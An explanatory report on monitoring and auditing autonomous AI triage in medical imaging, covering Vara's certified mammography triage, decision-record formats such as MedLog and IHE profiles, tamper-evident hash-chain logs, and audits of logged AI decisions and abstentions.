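On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced European certification for autonomous triage in organised breast screening. At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the software does not clear, and the certificate does not cover women with symptoms.

Vara cites its large German study, PRAIM, as evidence, but The Next Web notes that PRAIM tested a different mode, in which radiologists read every examination. MedTech Dive reports that Vara funded the study. Even with certification, whether programmes use the new mode depends on national guidelines, and Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, does not expect them to adopt it immediately.

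Muff attributes the certification largely to ATMON, which monitors the software at each site. ATMON first sets an operating point for the site, because the same threshold can clear very different shares of women on different machines. It then tracks changes in mammography hardware, the health of the computer system and daily performance signals. According to Muff's post for Vara, ATMON also tracks cancer detection and recall rates. If these measures move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Neither Muff's post nor the press release gives the limits or explains how a site qualifies to resume autonomous triage.

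This is abstention by a whole site: the software stops clearing anyone there, including women whose mammograms it would have scored correctly. Abstention by case depends on something about one image, such as a middling score, and doesn't affect other women's examinations. Abstention by site can respond to faults that no single score reveals. If a new machine lowers every score, for example, each mammogram looks reassuring on its own, and the fault is visible only as a sudden rise in clearances.

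Such a monitor could detect a large change within days. Vara does not list its daily signals, but the share of examinations cleared as normal is an obvious one. The 12 sites in PRAIM averaged about 1,900 examinations a month each, and at Vara's rate of tagging, about 1,100 of those would be cleared. At about 450 examinations a week, chance would typically move the weekly share by two or three percentage points, so a jump of ten points would stand out.

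A change in the cancer detection rate takes much longer to notice. A site of this size finds about 13 cancers a month. It would need about 11 months of data to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall of one fifth, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Even then, it would learn almost nothing about the women the software had cleared. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software found about one cancer per 7,700 examinations tagged normal, which amounts to one missed cancer every seven months at an average site. If that rate tripled, the site would find only about 2% fewer cancers, far too small a change to notice.

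ATMON must therefore rely mainly on indirect signs, such as a new machine or a shift in scores, to protect against missed cancers. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn that autonomous software may go on making errors until enough results accumulate to expose them. To catch problems earlier, they suggest checking whether new images resemble the training data and comparing the software's output with that of other models. They also want hospitals to track cases that the software never processed and to have a simple way to switch it off.

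Such a check would not help a woman whose cancer looks like normal tissue on a familiar machine, because the site would be working as intended when the software cleared her.

Returning a site to full reading also adds work all at once. At an average PRAIM site with double reading, radiologists would have to take back about 2,200 readings a month. Muff compares autonomous triage to an autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they need to take back control. Pilots stay on board while the autopilot flies, but a screening programme that used autonomous triage to manage with fewer radiologists might have nobody available to take over the reading. It would have to keep some spare capacity, which reduces the saving. It would also need to find and reread the mammograms that the software cleared between the start of the fault and the alarm.

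### The dispute over reporting without a reader

The argument for letting AI report examinations without a radiologist begins with the shortage of radiologists. Nash and colleagues put the British shortfall at 30%, rising to 40% by 2028, and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the alternative to an automated report is a long wait. In breast screening, Vara says that about 97% of mammograms are normal, yet European programmes pay two radiologists to read each one.

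But software can't identify all of that 97% with enough confidence to clear it. In PRAIM, it tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and those were already the quickest to read. Breast screening can also go from two readers to one instead of none. The Swedish MASAI trial cut reading workload by 44% while a radiologist still read every mammogram, which weakens the case for removing the last reader because of staff shortages. Most hospitals can't reduce reading this way for chest X-rays, which usually have only one reader.

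The remaining cases would also be harder. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray will tire faster and gradually lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees will never acquire it. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays into the worklist. That seems sensible, though reading them would use some of the time the software saved.

The main objection to removing the reader is that a model can repeat the same miss at every hospital that uses it, whereas a radiologist's blind spot affects only one worklist. Cleared cases also get no second opinion, so a hospital loses the routine audits in which it compares one reader's report with another's. But radiologists miss things too. In the Danish study, their reports missed 6.5% of critical findings and the software missed 0.2%, although it achieved this by declining more than nine in ten X-rays.

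Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists reread a random sample of the cleared X-rays. This could work well for chest X-rays. Rereading 5% of the 9,821 that ChestLink cleared in the British study would have found about 21 disagreements, probably only one of them clinically important.

Randomly rereading cleared mammograms could serve as a national check on autonomous mammography, but a single site would learn very little from it. Rereading 5% of a site's cleared examinations would mean about 55 a month, and at one missed cancer in 7,700, it would take nearly 12 years to find one. Vara processes more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If it cleared 57% of them and sites pooled their results, a 5% sample would find about one missed cancer a month.

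A separate objection is that patients may want a human reader even if the software makes fewer mistakes. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. They do not say who the respondents were, and people might answer differently if the choice were between an automated report today and a radiologist's report next month. They propose labelling automated reports and letting patients opt out, which respects the preference for a human reader without imposing it on everyone. But each patient who opts out needs a radiologist, and a service that planned its staffing around the software's coverage could have too few.

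## What a decision record contains

Noori and colleagues designed MedLog, a common format for decision records, for every kind of medical AI and have expanded it since 2025. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026), a notice from the Harvard laboratory behind the format, mentions four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. None involved medical images, so an imaging service would have to work out some details itself, especially for cases its model declines.

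### The nine fields of MedLog

A MedLog record covers one run of a model and has nine fields. The header holds the time, an identifier for the event and the version of the protocol. The model field identifies the model and its version, and links to the developer's documentation. The user field names the person or software that started the run, which in screening is usually the radiologists' worklist software. The target field identifies the patient, and the inputs field holds the data the model received. The artifacts field holds intermediate products, such as uncertainty estimates and heat maps of suspicious areas, while the outputs field holds whatever the software showed to people. The outcomes field records what clinicians then did and what happened to the patient, and the feedback field holds users' comments.

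A mammogram is too large to copy into every record, so MedLog stores identifiers that staff can use to find the images. This works only as long as the archive keeps the images unchanged. Many archives hold more than one version of a mammogram, so the identifier must point to the exact version the model received. A service could also store a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. An investigator could then confirm that the archived image is the one the model scored.

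Noori and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the artifacts, which are optional. That is reasonable for most software, but when a model declines cases because of uncertainty, the estimate is the reason for the decision, so the service should always store it. Their description of the fields doesn't mention thresholds. They also allow clinics with few resources to start with only the header, model and outputs. Those three fields would let a clinic count how often its model declined a case, but not find the patients affected.

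### How a record grows

The software builds a record from a series of messages. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification* defines five kinds of message, for the start of a run, an artifact, an output shown to a person, an outcome and feedback. The start message contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. The system writes each message only once, so it records a later diagnosis in a new message and leaves the old ones unchanged.

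When a model declines a case, it needs to log an output message with "no answer" as the output. If it produced no output, its record would look the same as that of a crashed run, which has an opening message and nothing after it, and anyone counting refusals would count crashes too.

The messages also have to be linked to each other. A message can carry one identifier shared by every message in the same run and another that points to the earlier message it expands on. Both are optional in version 0.0.1 of the interface, so a hospital could send a valid message reporting a cancer without linking it to any run. A screening service should make the run identifier compulsory.

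Even with the right identifier, it may be unclear whether an outcome relates to a particular decision. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong the link is. A biopsy of the suspicious area a week after recall is strong evidence of whether the model's answer was right. A cancer that another hospital finds two years later is weaker evidence, because it may not have been visible on the original mammogram.

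Noori and colleagues recommend logging in the background so that it never delays a result. Mastari (2026), in *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, suggests this only for urgent uses, such as analysing live video of an operation, and says software for consultation before or after surgery can finish its log entry before returning a result. Screening mammogram results can also wait a few seconds. If software cleared a woman before logging the decision, a crash in between would leave her with neither a radiologist's reading nor a record. An autonomous system should therefore store its entry before it removes a mammogram from the worklist.

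### What to store about a refusal

Mastari proposes recording each refusal as an event with a type, a trigger, a resulting state and any human override. Some types concern what the system can answer, for example when a question is out of scope or its sources conflict, and others concern what it is permitted to answer. The article contains no data, and Mastari runs a company that develops such specifications. The types suit software that answers questions from medical literature, so an imaging service would need its own list, such as the wrong number of images, poor image quality, a patient outside the approved group, an uncertain score, or a whole site returned to full reading.

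Fixed codes are easier to count than free text. If several reasons could apply, the record should give the check that stopped the case and mark the later checks as not run. For example, a mammogram rejected for having a fifth image might also have had an uncertain score, but this is unknown because the model never scored it.

When there is a score, the service should store both the raw score and the calibrated probability. The calibrated probability determines the routing, but staff need the raw score to apply a better calibration later. They can't always recover the raw score from the probability, because methods such as histogram binning give many raw scores the same probability. The calibration also needs its own version number, since a service can recalibrate a model without changing the model.

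The record should also show where the case was sent and whether it arrived. In the Thai eye clinics, a record that ended with "referred to a specialist" would not have shown whether the patient went. If a clinician did see the case, the record should show exactly what was on their screen, because the experiment with hospital doctors suggests that even a neutral message can change what they diagnose. The last items are each clinician's own decision, the time they made it and the final decision for the patient.

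### One declined mammogram

The invented record below puts these details into MedLog's nine fields. It uses the earlier mammography model, whose raw score of 0.50 corresponded to a cancer probability of 0.068 after correction for prevalence.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Run 4402, 12 March 2025, 10:42 |
| Model | Version 4.2, calibration version 7 |
| User | Worklist software at site 6 |
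| Target | Patient pseudonym K93 |
| Inputs | Identifiers and hashes of four images; image check passed |
| Artifacts | Raw score 0.50; calibrated probability 0.068 |
| Outputs | No answer: uncertain score. Policy 3: clear below 0.003, recall above 0.08. Sent to double reading. Message on screen: "No AI result: read as usual" |
| Outcomes | Radiologist A: no recall. Radiologist B: recall. Consensus conference: no recall. Added 14 months later: cancer in the left breast |
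| Feedback | None |

An investigator needs the thresholds to tell whether the software followed the service's rule. A probability of 0.068 falls between 0.003 and 0.08, so the referral was correct under policy 3. If the upper threshold had been 0.055, the referral would have been a fault, because the software should have recommended recall.

If the record did not include the message shown on the screen, nobody could tell whether the AI might have influenced the radiologists. They could have seen the probability of 6.8%, a message that there was no result, or nothing at all.

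Without the individual readings, the record would show only that the programme did not recall the woman. It would look as if both radiologists had missed the cancer, when in fact one wanted to recall her and the conference decided against it. If both had missed it, their readings would need review, but this case calls for a review of how the conference reaches its decisions.

Recording the reason for refusal matters less in this example, because an investigator could work it out from the probability and the thresholds. If the image check had failed, recording the reason would be essential, because there would be no probability.

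### Thresholds as policy

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Palamadai Chandrasekaran, 2026) sets out six principles for systems that can decline. Designers should make uncertainty explicit, treat deferral as an outcome in its own right, and keep thresholds outside the model, recorded as policy. They should also publish evidence of calibration, report results for each type of answer, and keep enough information to reconstruct the model version, data split, thresholds and commands behind an evaluation. The paper's model judges pairs of written statements, so the paper does not test these principles on medical images.

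Keeping thresholds outside the model lets a service change them without retraining and give each change a version number. Investigators can also replay a decision by applying a different policy to the stored probability. At a probability of 0.068, policy 3 refers the woman to two radiologists. A policy for tired radiologists, who make more errors, has an upper threshold of 0.055 and recalls her directly. Policy 3 would also recall her directly without the prevalence correction, because it would compare the raw score of 0.50 with the threshold of 0.08. Investigators therefore need the calibration version as well as the thresholds.

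Replay needs only simple arithmetic, so a service could test a proposed policy on a year of records before adopting it. The test would show how many cases the policy would send to radiologists, but not how the radiologists would read them. To recompute the score itself, the hospital needs the original images and a working copy of the old model, which a vendor may no longer have after several updates.

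The stored policy must include the exact decision rule as well as the thresholds, because two rules can use the same thresholds and reach opposite decisions. Palamadai Chandrasekaran's formula, for example, returns the most probable answer as long as at least one answer reaches its own threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.02 for cancer and 0.98 for normal, and a woman's probabilities are 0.03 for cancer and 0.97 for normal. Only cancer reaches its threshold, but the formula would clear her because normal is more probable. A rule that returned the answer that reached its threshold would recall her.

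Palamadai Chandrasekaran also notes that being able to audit a decision does not guarantee that it was correct.

### Standards for sharing results

The details in a record come from several sources. The vendor's software has the score, the worklist has the routing, the reporting system has the radiologists' decisions, and a cancer registry may have the outcome. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation that helps medical systems work together, publishes guides, called profiles, on how to exchange such information. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) presents four of them, covering the AI workflow, the results, the assessment of the results and the final report.

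Software that follows IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* profile (2022) can store a model's results as a DICOM structured report, a document made up of coded entries that other programs can read. According to IHE-Europe, the entries can include findings, measurements, locations and references to images. The profile also sets minimum requirements for how a radiologist's screen displays each type of entry, according to IHE's summary, *AI Results*.

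IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), still a trial version, describes how to record a radiologist's or another assessor's assessment of each AI result. The assessor can mark the result as accepted, modified, rejected or impossible to judge, and can add a finding that the AI missed. When a corrected version replaces a result, the original stays in the archive, hidden from ordinary users. IHE also strongly recommends an audit trail of when and where systems distribute and display results, which would help establish whether a radiologist had a result on the screen.

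AIRA covers only results that exist as DICOM objects, and a refusal may not create one. If the model declines a mammogram and the radiologist then marks a tumour, the radiologist would naturally code the finding as "added", which IHE defines as a finding the AI missed and counts as a false negative in its performance measures. A model could therefore appear to miss every cancer it had correctly referred. A service can prevent this by having the software store its refusal as a result, or by checking the decision record before counting misses.

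The code "accepted" can also mislead, because it does not show whether a radiologist confirmed the finding. When a hospital uses AIRA to monitor performance, staff must document every incorrect finding, and the software can automatically accept the rest, even if nobody looked at them closely.

The American College of Radiology's registry for AI results can use the same DICOM format. *Assess AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) requires hospitals to send only final radiology reports. This avoids counting drafts, but the final report alone won't show whether a radiologist changed their mind after seeing the AI's output.

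Outside the imaging department, hospitals increasingly exchange data using a standard called FHIR. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from HL7, which maintains the standard, defines a tag for any data that AI has influenced. The tag does not indicate whether a clinician checked the data. A separate provenance entry can identify the model, the inputs and the people involved. But if a model declines a case, there may be no data to tag, and AIRA has the same gap. MedLog could fill it, because Noori and colleagues designed its records to link to FHIR entries for patients, clinicians and audit events.

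### Detecting later changes

After a missed cancer, a hospital or vendor might be tempted to alter the stored threshold. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses a common safeguard called a hash chain. The system calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's contents, its position in the sequence and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

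Here H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change in the text changes the code. If someone changes a threshold in entry 5,000, its hash no longer matches the one used to calculate the hash of entry 5,001. A later diagnosis is added as a new message at the end, so it does not break the chain.

The hash chain cannot stop an administrator who controls the whole log from altering it. With 8,000 entries, the administrator could change entry 5,000 and recalculate the last 3,001 hashes in moments. *aiAuthZ* therefore recommends regularly copying the latest hash to a separate system that allows additions but no changes. If the hospital does this every night, an administrator can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last copy.

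Deleting the newest entries is even easier. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes an assistant that watches a user's screen, notes that the assistant's hash chain still passes every check if someone removes the end, because the remaining entries form a valid chain. A copy of the latest hash on another system would reveal the deletion if the copy was made after those entries were written.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for software that coordinates care, adds a hash of the information available before the system proposes an action. For a mammogram, the hash could show whether the model had the woman's earlier images when it scored the new ones. If someone added the earlier images to the record afterwards, the hash would not match.

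None of these methods can show that every examination has an entry, or that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a model reports the wrong version number, for example, these methods will preserve the error.

### Protecting patients and clinicians

A complete set of records would reveal which women had cancer and which radiologists missed it. Noori and colleagues recommend pseudonyms, strict access controls, and links to clinical data instead of copies. A hospital can keep the full records on its own systems and share only totals. It must keep the key to the pseudonyms until it has added diagnoses from later years.

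Deleting old patient data would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive details and calculating the chain from hashes of those details. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted details and adds an entry recording the deletion, leaving the decision and the chain intact.

The hashes can still reveal information. If the system hashes a ten-digit patient number on its own, an attacker can hash all ten billion possibilities to find the match. Adding a secret value before hashing prevents this. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that the size of an encrypted record can also reveal information, and proposes evidence records that are all the same size. Otherwise, a woman whose mammogram went to a consensus conference would have a longer record than most, and anyone who could see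 the file sizes might guess that a radiologist had found something suspicious.

Noori and colleagues warn that someone with many pairs of a model's inputs and outputs could imitate it, or work out which patients' data its developers used to train it. They suggest contracts and technical limits on access. A vendor that refused to release any scores would protect its product but leave the hospital unable to replay any decision.

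### How much to log

Noori and colleagues estimate that logging all the AI in a hospital could produce gigabytes to terabytes of data a day. To reduce the volume, a hospital could keep detailed records during a trial or after an update, then log only a sample of cases or those that seem risky. HL7 says that its fullest level of detail may not be justified after a model's initial use. Logging less also exposes fewer patients' data if someone breaks into the system, and clinicians may be more willing to work with software that does not store their every action.

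Storage is a weak argument against keeping basic records of mammograms. If each record takes 5 kilobytes, an average site in the German study, with about 1,900 examinations a month, would need less than 10 megabytes a month. The argument is much stronger for heat maps, because storing four 10-megabyte maps per examination would bring the monthly total to about 76 gigabytes.

Sampling can also lose the most important cases, such as the 20 cancers in the German study's AI group that the software had tagged normal. If the programme had kept records for a random 5% of the examinations tagged normal, it would have recorded one of those cancers on average, with about a one in three chance of recording none. Keeping records only for high-risk cases would be worse, because these women had low scores. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that risk-based logging can miss failures that develop slowly among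 apparently low-risk cases.

In their Vietnamese pilot, the system created a record only when the model's predicted probability passed 50% and triggered an alert. Those records were enough to study the alerts, but a screening service with the same design would have no record of any woman the software cleared.

A sensible compromise is to keep a basic record for every examination, including the threshold in force and the message shown to the radiologist, and to store large files such as heat maps only for a random sample. If the hospital keeps the images and the vendor keeps the old model, they can recreate a missing heat map later, but not the threshold or the message, which take only a few bytes to store.

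The service should also settle its logging rules in advance. Noori and colleagues warn that a system could appear safer only because someone had narrowed its logging criteria. If the rules have version numbers, as the thresholds do, a reviewer can check whether a fall in recorded errors began on the day the rules changed.

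## What audits of logged decisions can show

Hospitals often monitor radiology AI through informal feedback, occasional audits of past cases and reports of harm, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. A full set of decision records allows a more systematic check. The largest published examples are the MedLog pilots described by Noori and colleagues, none of which involved medical images. Two are still useful to an imaging service because their records exposed faults that earlier testing had missed.

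### Alarms in intensive care

At the University Hospital of Bern, software called BEACON estimates every five minutes the risk that a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail, and raises an alarm if the risk is high. Doctors had noticed frequent alarms just after admission. Noori and colleagues checked this against 223,840 records from 212 admissions and found that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour. Alarms in that hour were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated, so they did little to identify who was in danger. The hospital now withholds alarms from doctors during the first hour, which is abstention based on time instead of uncertainty.

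The records also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside could see. The average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when a patient's last blood test was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old, even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, and the model had apparently learned to treat the lack of a recent test as a sign of health. An earlier study on stored data found only a minor effect, but it excluded times when key measurements were missing.

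An imaging model could learn a similar shortcut. If radiographers take extra views when something looks wrong, for example, a model might treat a standard set of images as evidence that the case is normal. An auditor can look for this by checking whether the average score varies with details that should not affect it, such as the number of images or the time of day.

### Missed appointments

The New York pilot covered a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. Over eight months, the pilot produced 2.9 million records. The model's AUC was only 0.646, and it fell by up to 0.084 during heat waves, storms and floods. The team found the drop by linking the records to the US National Weather Service's archive. An imaging service could similarly link its records to the dates of machine repairs and software upgrades.

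The model also predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, when they actually missed 58.5%. Only 2,122 of the records were for evening appointments, so this error changed the overall average by about 0.02 percentage points. A check of the whole log would not have found it. A mammography service with one unusual scanner could have the same problem, so it needs to check each scanner separately.

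These audits were quick because the outcomes were known quickly. The outcome in Bern was whether a patient deteriorated within eight hours, and in New York it was whether a patient turned up. Screening programmes have to wait much longer for outcomes.

### Scans that stopped getting results

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging programs, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. These programs mostly outline organs or process images, and do not decide whether a patient is ill. One outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain. Its monthly rate of technical failures rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different. The team found only when it compared them in an annual review that many came from new photon-counting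 CT scanners, which often produce large images and thin slices that caused the failures.

While it developed a new model, the clinic stopped sending the program images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres. Declining these scans at the start saved time, because a failed run often took more than an hour, while specialists could outline the arteries without AI in a median of 44 minutes. But scans that would have been logged as failures now never start a run, so the failure rate falls even though those patients still get no AI result. An auditor should therefore also track the share of all eligible scans that get a result.

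Two other programs stopped running. In one case, someone had renamed a series of MRI images, so the routing rule no longer matched it. Cook and colleagues noticed the problem because the weekly number of runs had dropped to zero. An error count would not have revealed it, because a program that does not run produces no errors.

### Updates and unsuitable patients

The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, advises British hospitals to monitor whether staff use the software as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. The guidance describes two cases in which an update changed the results. In one, a routine upgrade to the mammography system at a breast screening site tripled the AI's recall rate, to nearly half of all examinations. Setting a new threshold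 for the upgraded system solved the problem.

In the other case, the update changed the AI itself, a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans. An audit compared the two versions on the same scans and found that they disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. Because both versions were run on the same scans, a change in the patients can't explain the differences, but the comparison doesn't show which version is right. For software that clears mammograms, this kind of comparison would also show whether two versions disagree about which women to clear, even if both clear 57% of them.

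In another case, which the Royal College of Radiologists labels as hypothetical, a tool moves abnormal head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child has bleeding in the brain, but the tool is not approved for children and doesn't prioritise the scan. The radiographer sees the abnormality and says nothing, assuming that the AI will flag it. The radiologist reaches the scan several hours later. The hospital then changes its system to put every child's head CT at the top of the list.

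Here the software was right not to assess the child, but nobody knew that the child had not been assessed. An auditor could compare patients' ages with the software's approved age range to find such cases before anyone was harmed. The cases would not show up in the error rate, because the software gave no answer that could be wrong.

### Auditing a tool for collapsed lungs

The same guidance gives an example protocol for auditing software that detects pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The hospital first runs the software in shadow mode, with its results hidden from clinicians, and compares those results with the radiologists' reports. Experts review the disagreements. The hospital can then calculate the share of all confirmed cases that the software found but the reports had missed. It repeats the audit once clinicians can see the results.

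The simple version of the audit reviews only the X-rays that the AI flagged for pneumothorax, so it shows how many flags were correct but cannot find cases the AI missed. The fuller version uses language software to search all the radiologists' reports, so it can find cases where the radiologist reported a pneumothorax and the AI did not. Neither version finds a pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the AI missed, because the protocol counts their agreement that an X-ray is clear as correct.

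The protocol also has no category for cases the software declines. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax, and the software flags 80, clears 5 and declines 15. Its sensitivity is 94% if the audit leaves out the declined cases and 80% if it counts them as misses. Both figures are defensible, but if a hospital switched from one method to the other, its reported sensitivity would change even if the software performed the same.

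The guidance suggests, for example, that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% between two audits could trigger a closer review. A rise of that size could easily be due to chance if each audit covered 100 X-rays, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if each covered 300.

### Too many refusals, or too few

The best published audit of refusals in imaging is *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025). Brant, Singh and colleagues studied Google's retinal software after it had screened about 600,000 patients. They drew a random sample roughly once a quarter between 2019 and 2023, and ophthalmologists graded one photograph from each of 4,537 patients.

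The software rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. The software therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could grade. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues explain that the quality threshold was set high to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle adjust it.

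The refusals also helped some patients with severe disease. All 146 of these patients received a referral, and the published figures imply that about a dozen got one because the software could not grade their photographs. A lower rejection rate would have spared some patients a journey, but those dozen referrals would then have depended on the software diagnosing the patients correctly.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a different product with the opposite problem. At a health centre in Moga, India, the software accepted 99.5% of eyes as gradable, while human graders considered 50 of the 686 impossible to assess. The software rejected only four of those 50 and gave answers on the other 46. Someone who saw only its log would find almost no refusals and might conclude that the photographs were excellent.

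Neither study shows how the rejection rate changed over time. Brant and colleagues sampled every quarter but report a single rate for the whole period, so readers could miss a deteriorating camera or an improvement in a clinic's lighting. The closest data to a record of change over time are the Mayo Clinic's monthly failure rates, but those cover crashes rather than decisions to decline.

### Cleared cases and missing outcomes

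If software clears a mammogram without a human reader, the outcome field in its record stays empty until a cancer appears. An empty field may mean that the woman is healthy, that she has a cancer nobody has found, or that another hospital found one and did not tell the programme.

Radiologists read declined cases straight away, so a screening service soon knows far more about them than about the cases its software cleared. Six months after launch, nearly all the known cancers will be among the women whose mammograms radiologists read. An auditor who calculated sensitivity from known cancers at that point would conclude that the software had missed almost nothing, even though cancers it missed may not have been diagnosed yet.

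Rereading a random sample of cleared examinations gives an earlier answer. If the true rate of missed cancer is p, the chance of finding none in n examinations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding none:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Suppose a programme clears 60,000 examinations and radiologists reread 3,000 of them (5%). If they find no cancer, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cleared examinations contain a missed cancer. In India, the software missed no referrals among 146 patients with severe eye disease, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate for such patients at about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the software has led to referrals for at least 22,200 patients with severe disease, so even a 2% miss rate would mean about 450 patients sent home. Their sample also excluded photographs that the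 graders could not agree on, which were probably among the hardest.

A limit of 1 per 1,000 would allow 60 missed cancers among the 60,000 women. At the rate in the German study's AI group, one in 7,700, about eight would be missed. If the true rate were three times as high as in that group, the programme would still have a 31% chance of finding no missed cancers in its sample. An audit that finds no misses can therefore rule out a very high miss rate, but it can't show that the software is performing as well as it did in the study.

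The calculation also assumes that the second reading finds every cancer, but it will miss some. In the study of Google's mammography system, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7% over 39 months. If the auditing radiologist did no better, the upper limit would rise from 1 to 2.3 per 1,000. Blum and colleagues followed women for only one year and found that double reading had a sensitivity of 88.5%, which would give a limit of 1.1. Both studies may overestimate the auditor's sensitivity, because the cancers that software clears are likely to be the ones that look most like normal tissue. For chest X-rays, Vasilev and colleagues give radiologists' sensitivity as 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease.

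A programme can find more missed cancers with the same 3,000 readings by oversampling examinations that scored close to the threshold. Suppose eight of the 60,000 cleared women have cancer, and four of those eight are among the 6,000 women whose scores were closest to the threshold. A purely random sample would include 0.4 cancers on average. Randomly selecting 1,500 examinations from the 6,000 and 1,500 from the other 54,000 would include 1.1. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor must then weight each examination from the first group by 4 and each from the second by 36. The programme can sample this way only if the log holds a score for every cleared case.

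### Reading a log for trouble

Since outcomes arrive late, a service also has to watch for indirect signs, such as a change in the abstention rate. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes a method from manufacturing, in which staff calculate the normal range of a measure and investigate values outside it. If a model usually declines 20% of cases and a site has 450 examinations a week, commonly used limits would be about 14% and 26%. The rate would fall outside these limits by chance about once in 370 checks. A service that checked 20 measures this way every week would get about three false alarms a year.

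An abstention rate can rise for harmless reasons other than chance. In an invented example, the rate rises from 20% to 26% in a month with 2,000 examinations, far more than chance would explain.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: examinations | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| January: declined | 225 (15%) | 175 (35%) | 400 (20%) |
| February: examinations | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
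| February: declined | 135 (15%) | 385 (35%) | 520 (26%) |

The model treats each scanner's images as it did before. Scanner A was out of service for part of February, so more women went to scanner B. The table does give reason to look into scanner B, but it already did in January, when the total looked normal. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the women who attended differed greatly from week to week, which made real drift hard to detect.

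Scores can also differ between scanners for reasons unrelated to the women screened. In the Swiss study, Blum and colleagues found that, at the same threshold, the algorithm flagged 23.5% of mammograms from a Siemens machine and only 5.0% from a Philips machine. Cancer was about equally common in both groups, and a large gap in scores remained after adjusting for age, breast density and family history. The algorithm's sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens images and 65.7% on the Philips ones. A service could have spotted the difference in flag rates within weeks, long before it had enough cancers to measure sensitivity.

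Checking calibration by month and scanner takes longer. Suppose radiologists read 500 referred mammograms from one scanner in a month, and the model's average cancer probability for them was 2%. The service should expect about 10 cancers. If it finds four or fewer, the probabilities may be too high for that scanner. But even if the probabilities are accurate, a count that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a service with three scanners should expect about one such month a year. The month may also have included more low-risk women, or some biopsy results may not have arrived yet.

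Referral rates can differ between patient groups because the model performs worse on one group, or because that group's images are harder for anyone to read. In the Indian audit, the ophthalmologists also rejected more photographs of older patients, so the software was not the only cause of the difference. Those patients still face extra journeys, but the finding suggests trying pupil dilation or better cameras before retraining the model.

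Small groups add false alarms of their own. In Bern, Noori and colleagues used a running total, called CUSUM, to monitor the gap in AUC between men and women:

new total = max(0, old total + latest gap − usual gap − allowance)

Small deviations in the same direction add up, so the method can detect a slow decline that would not show in any single month. The total for circulatory failure briefly passed its warning level of 0.225 when the gap reached 0.311 in one 18-day period, then fell again. The team thinks the spike probably came from small numbers of patients. The whole pilot included only 64 women, and the team had estimated the usual gap from just two periods.

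Auditors can use overrides, in which a clinician rejects the model's output, to choose cases to examine, but they still need the outcome to decide who was right. In the Vietnamese pilot, clinicians ignored more alerts for patients with the most severe tetanus, possibly because they already knew how ill those patients were. For one patient, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts that came in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe stage. At the Mayo Clinic, one new user responding to the wrong program's results caused a sudden jump in the number of results that radiologists accepted or rejected.

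### Audits that start with a complaint

Many investigations begin when a patient or doctor reports that something went wrong, which is a good way to learn about one case but a poor way to judge a system. Suppose software clears 60,000 women, 30 of whom have cancer, and 10 of those 30 later complain. A review of the 10 complaints will find that the software was wrong every time, although only 1 in 2,000 of the women it cleared had cancer. It will also find that all 10 had low scores, as did every other woman the software cleared. If eight of the 10 were examined on the same scanner, the reviewers would need to know how many of the 60,000 were too, because if the share was also 80%, the scanner was no more common among the complaints than among all the cleared cases.

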